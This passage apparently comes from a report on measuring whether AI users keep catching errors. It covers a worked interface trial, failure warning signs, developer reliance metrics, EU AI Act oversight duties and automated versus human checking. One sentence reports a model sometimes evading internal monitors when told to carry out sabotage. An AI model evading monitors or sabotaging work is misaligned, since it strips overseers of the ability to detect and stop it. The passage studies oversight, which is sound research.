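| Catch rate | 61% → 62% | 59% → 52% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% → 15% | 16% → 14% |
| Contracts opened during the detection test | 85% → 85% | 84% → 74% |
| Score on the test without AI | 70% → 71% | 71% → 70% |
| Estimated accuracy of finished work | 92.2% → 97.0% | 91.8% → 96.2% |

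The compact group's catch rate is 2 points lower than the clause group's at baseline and 10 points lower in month 6. With seven errors in each test, the correlation between a person's two scores is about 0.4, so we would expect 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points of the original gap to remain. The estimated effect of the compact view is therefore −10 + 0.8 = −9.2 points. The standard error is about 2.1 points, which gives a 90% interval from −12.7 to −5.7. The whole interval is below −5, so the developer keeps the clause view.

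A developer that tracked only accuracy would have released the compact view. If users repair every error they catch, the compact group's accuracy was 1 − 0.20 × 0.41 = 91.8% at baseline and 1 − 0.08 × 0.48 = 96.2% in month 6. Accuracy rose by more than four points, even though the catch rate fell by seven, because the new model made far fewer errors. The clause group's accuracy was less than a point higher, a difference that would be easy to overlook. But if an unfamiliar kind of contract pushed the error rate back up to 20%, compact users would miss 96 errors in every 1,000 summaries and clause users would miss 76. Both figures are probably too low, since people tend to check less carefully at work than in a test.

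Judging by the other rows, the compact group seems more likely to have lost the habit of checking than the skill of catching errors. If users caught errors only in summaries whose contracts they opened, the group caught about 70% of the errors in those summaries both at baseline (59/84) and in month 6 (52/74). Its false alarms fell slightly and its score without AI hardly changed. This evidence is not conclusive, because users chose which contracts to open and may have opened the ones that already looked suspicious. In a separate trial, the developer could test a compact view that opens the contract automatically for important clauses.

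Dropout is unlikely to explain the result. To bring the estimate back to −5 points, the 92 compact users who missed the final tests would have had to catch about 14 points more of the errors than the analysis predicts, while the clause users who missed the tests did no better than predicted.

### Signs that a run has failed

Evaluators should write down their warning signs before the trial, because people who get an inconvenient result are tempted to look for faults they would otherwise not have noticed.

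| Warning sign | What may have happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More than a fifth of users catch all seven errors | The errors are too easy, so the test can't show improvement | Replace the easiest items after the pilot; if the problem appears later, report that the test had a ceiling |
| Dropout differs by more than 10 points between groups | One interface drove away a particular kind of user | Offer missing users a short test and recalculate under several assumptions |
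| Scores without AI jump, with very fast or strangely uniform answers | Users consulted an assistant | Repeat that test with a supervised sample |
| The catch rate for one item jumps while the others stay level | Someone shared the item | Remove it from both waves and recalculate |
| Many users see the other group's interface | The groups had similar experiences | Report the effect of assignment and do not treat a null result as reassurance |
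| The catch rate is close to the false-alarm rate | Users guessed or did not understand the task | Rewrite the instructions and run another pilot |

The threshold for ceiling scores allows for luck. If users catch 60% of errors on average and differ as much as the sample-size calculations assumed, about 7% should catch all seven. If 20% of a group do so, that group probably received an easier test.

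Leaks are a serious risk with only 60 contracts. Each user sees 28 of them over the two detection tests, so each contract reaches about 280 of the 600 users. Peh and colleagues describe computerised tests that limit how often any one item appears. A developer could double the number of contracts or give users in the same office different ones.

Some people read contracts quickly, so speed alone does not prove that someone used an assistant. Evaluators can ask a few follow-up questions about a user's answers. Peh and colleagues cite research on programming courses in which about a third of students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test. People can also fail to explain work they did themselves, so a poor answer should lead to a supervised retest, not an accusation.

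Users can also use an interface assigned to another group. In the study by OpenAI and MIT, people assigned to use voice could still type, because the researchers had no technical way to turn text off. The developer of the contract assistant should record which interface each person actually used.

### What developers measure now

Recent safety reports include some measures related to reliance, but these mostly score the model rather than its users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, rates how well the model follows OpenAI's standards on "emotional reliance" when the user is under 18. Anthropic's standard safety evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 cover how it handles requests related to Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. In one wellbeing test, Claude continues real conversations in which users had talked about suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic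 checks whether it can recover from an older model's poor replies. A model could do well on all of these even if its users failed to catch its factual errors.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion to the four-week experiment, used automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 people. It also tracked the usage of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. A developer can evidently track the same people for that long, but would have to add a test to learn whether they catch errors.

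*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that an exchange could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. It lists reliance and dependency among the factors that raise this potential. Moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common over time in conversations that users submitted as feedback, but the paper notes that the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Anthropic adds that snapshots of conversations cannot directly confirm harm.

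Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands comes closer, but it tested each person only once, so it could not show whether months of use had changed anyone's ability to notice such commands.

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that measuring overreliance should become central to both research and deployment. They distinguish it from long-term dependence, a habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement, and note that either can occur without the other, so a questionnaire about dependence can't replace a catch rate. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, heavier users who discussed impersonal topics became more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers suggest studying whether such people are handing over their decisions and losing confidence in their own. Giving the same people an error-detection test would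 help answer that question.

### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

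These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need. It sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

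Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An assistant that summarises contracts for a law firm would probably not count as high-risk.

The amendment also softened a duty that already applies more widely. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding. A company could satisfy this duty with a training course, without testing whether people catch more errors afterwards.

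*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A randomised trial of two interfaces would address part of that gap by showing whether people are more likely to catch errors with one design than with the other.

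Regulators could ask for such evidence without a new law. According to the law firm Steptoe, providers of high-risk systems must still have a plan for monitoring them after release, and the Commission must issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The template could suggest regularly testing whether the people who oversee the system catch its errors, but the guidance would not oblige anyone to run the test.

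### Incentives, delay and automated checking

A developer has little reason to publish evidence that its product makes people worse at catching mistakes. The best remedy is for it to give up control of the results before anyone knows them, as in the trial run by outside researchers. The study by OpenAI and MIT is somewhat encouraging because it reported that people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But four of its eleven authors worked at OpenAI, and a company can always decline to start a study. Large customers have more influence than researchers do. A law firm choosing between two assistants could ask both vendors for independent results, although a small firm would probably have to accept whatever the vendor offered.

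Developers may also publish poor human scores when doing so helps them sell something, as Anthropic did when it argued for replacing manual approval of commands with an automatic check. Its figures may well be right, but a company might not be as open about a result that made its product look bad.

Another objection is that a six-month trial will describe a model that no longer exists. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by the end of that month had added appendices on two more models and an always-on agent. A trial that compares interfaces can be less affected by such changes than one that compares models, because both groups get each update at the same time and the saved errors stay the same. The quarterly panel can also test people within weeks of a release.

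This reply fails if an interface has different effects with different models. Suppose the compact view lowered the catch rate by 4 points with the old model and would lower it by 14 with the new one. A trial that spanned both might give an estimate of about 9 points, which would be wrong for both models. A developer should therefore repeat at least a small trial after a major update, because the earlier result is a reason to expect an effect but doesn't establish its size with the new model.

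The hardest objection to answer is that software may soon do most of the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while people blocked 143. People caught only 6 of the 116 that the check allowed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

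But automatic checks have weaknesses too. Those Venkat and Anjali tested withheld wrong database answers only slightly more often than right ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on people for difficult cases. OpenAI's internal monitoring alerts staff who can stop the model's work, and Anthropic's check returns control to the user after it blocks the model three times in a row. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

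So someone still needs to be good at catching errors, but perhaps only a small group of specialists. For everyone else, the errors that matter will increasingly be the ones that automatic checks miss. A developer should therefore run those checks on every item in a detection test first, and report separately the share of the remaining errors that users catch.

That could become expensive. If a check caught 89% of faulty summaries, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, specialists would need about 545 faulty summaries to find 60 that it missed. At an error rate of 8%, they would have to read roughly 6,800 summaries, which would cost about $128,000, nearly as much as the whole trial. The developer could plant errors that the check is known to miss, but users may find those easier to catch than natural ones.
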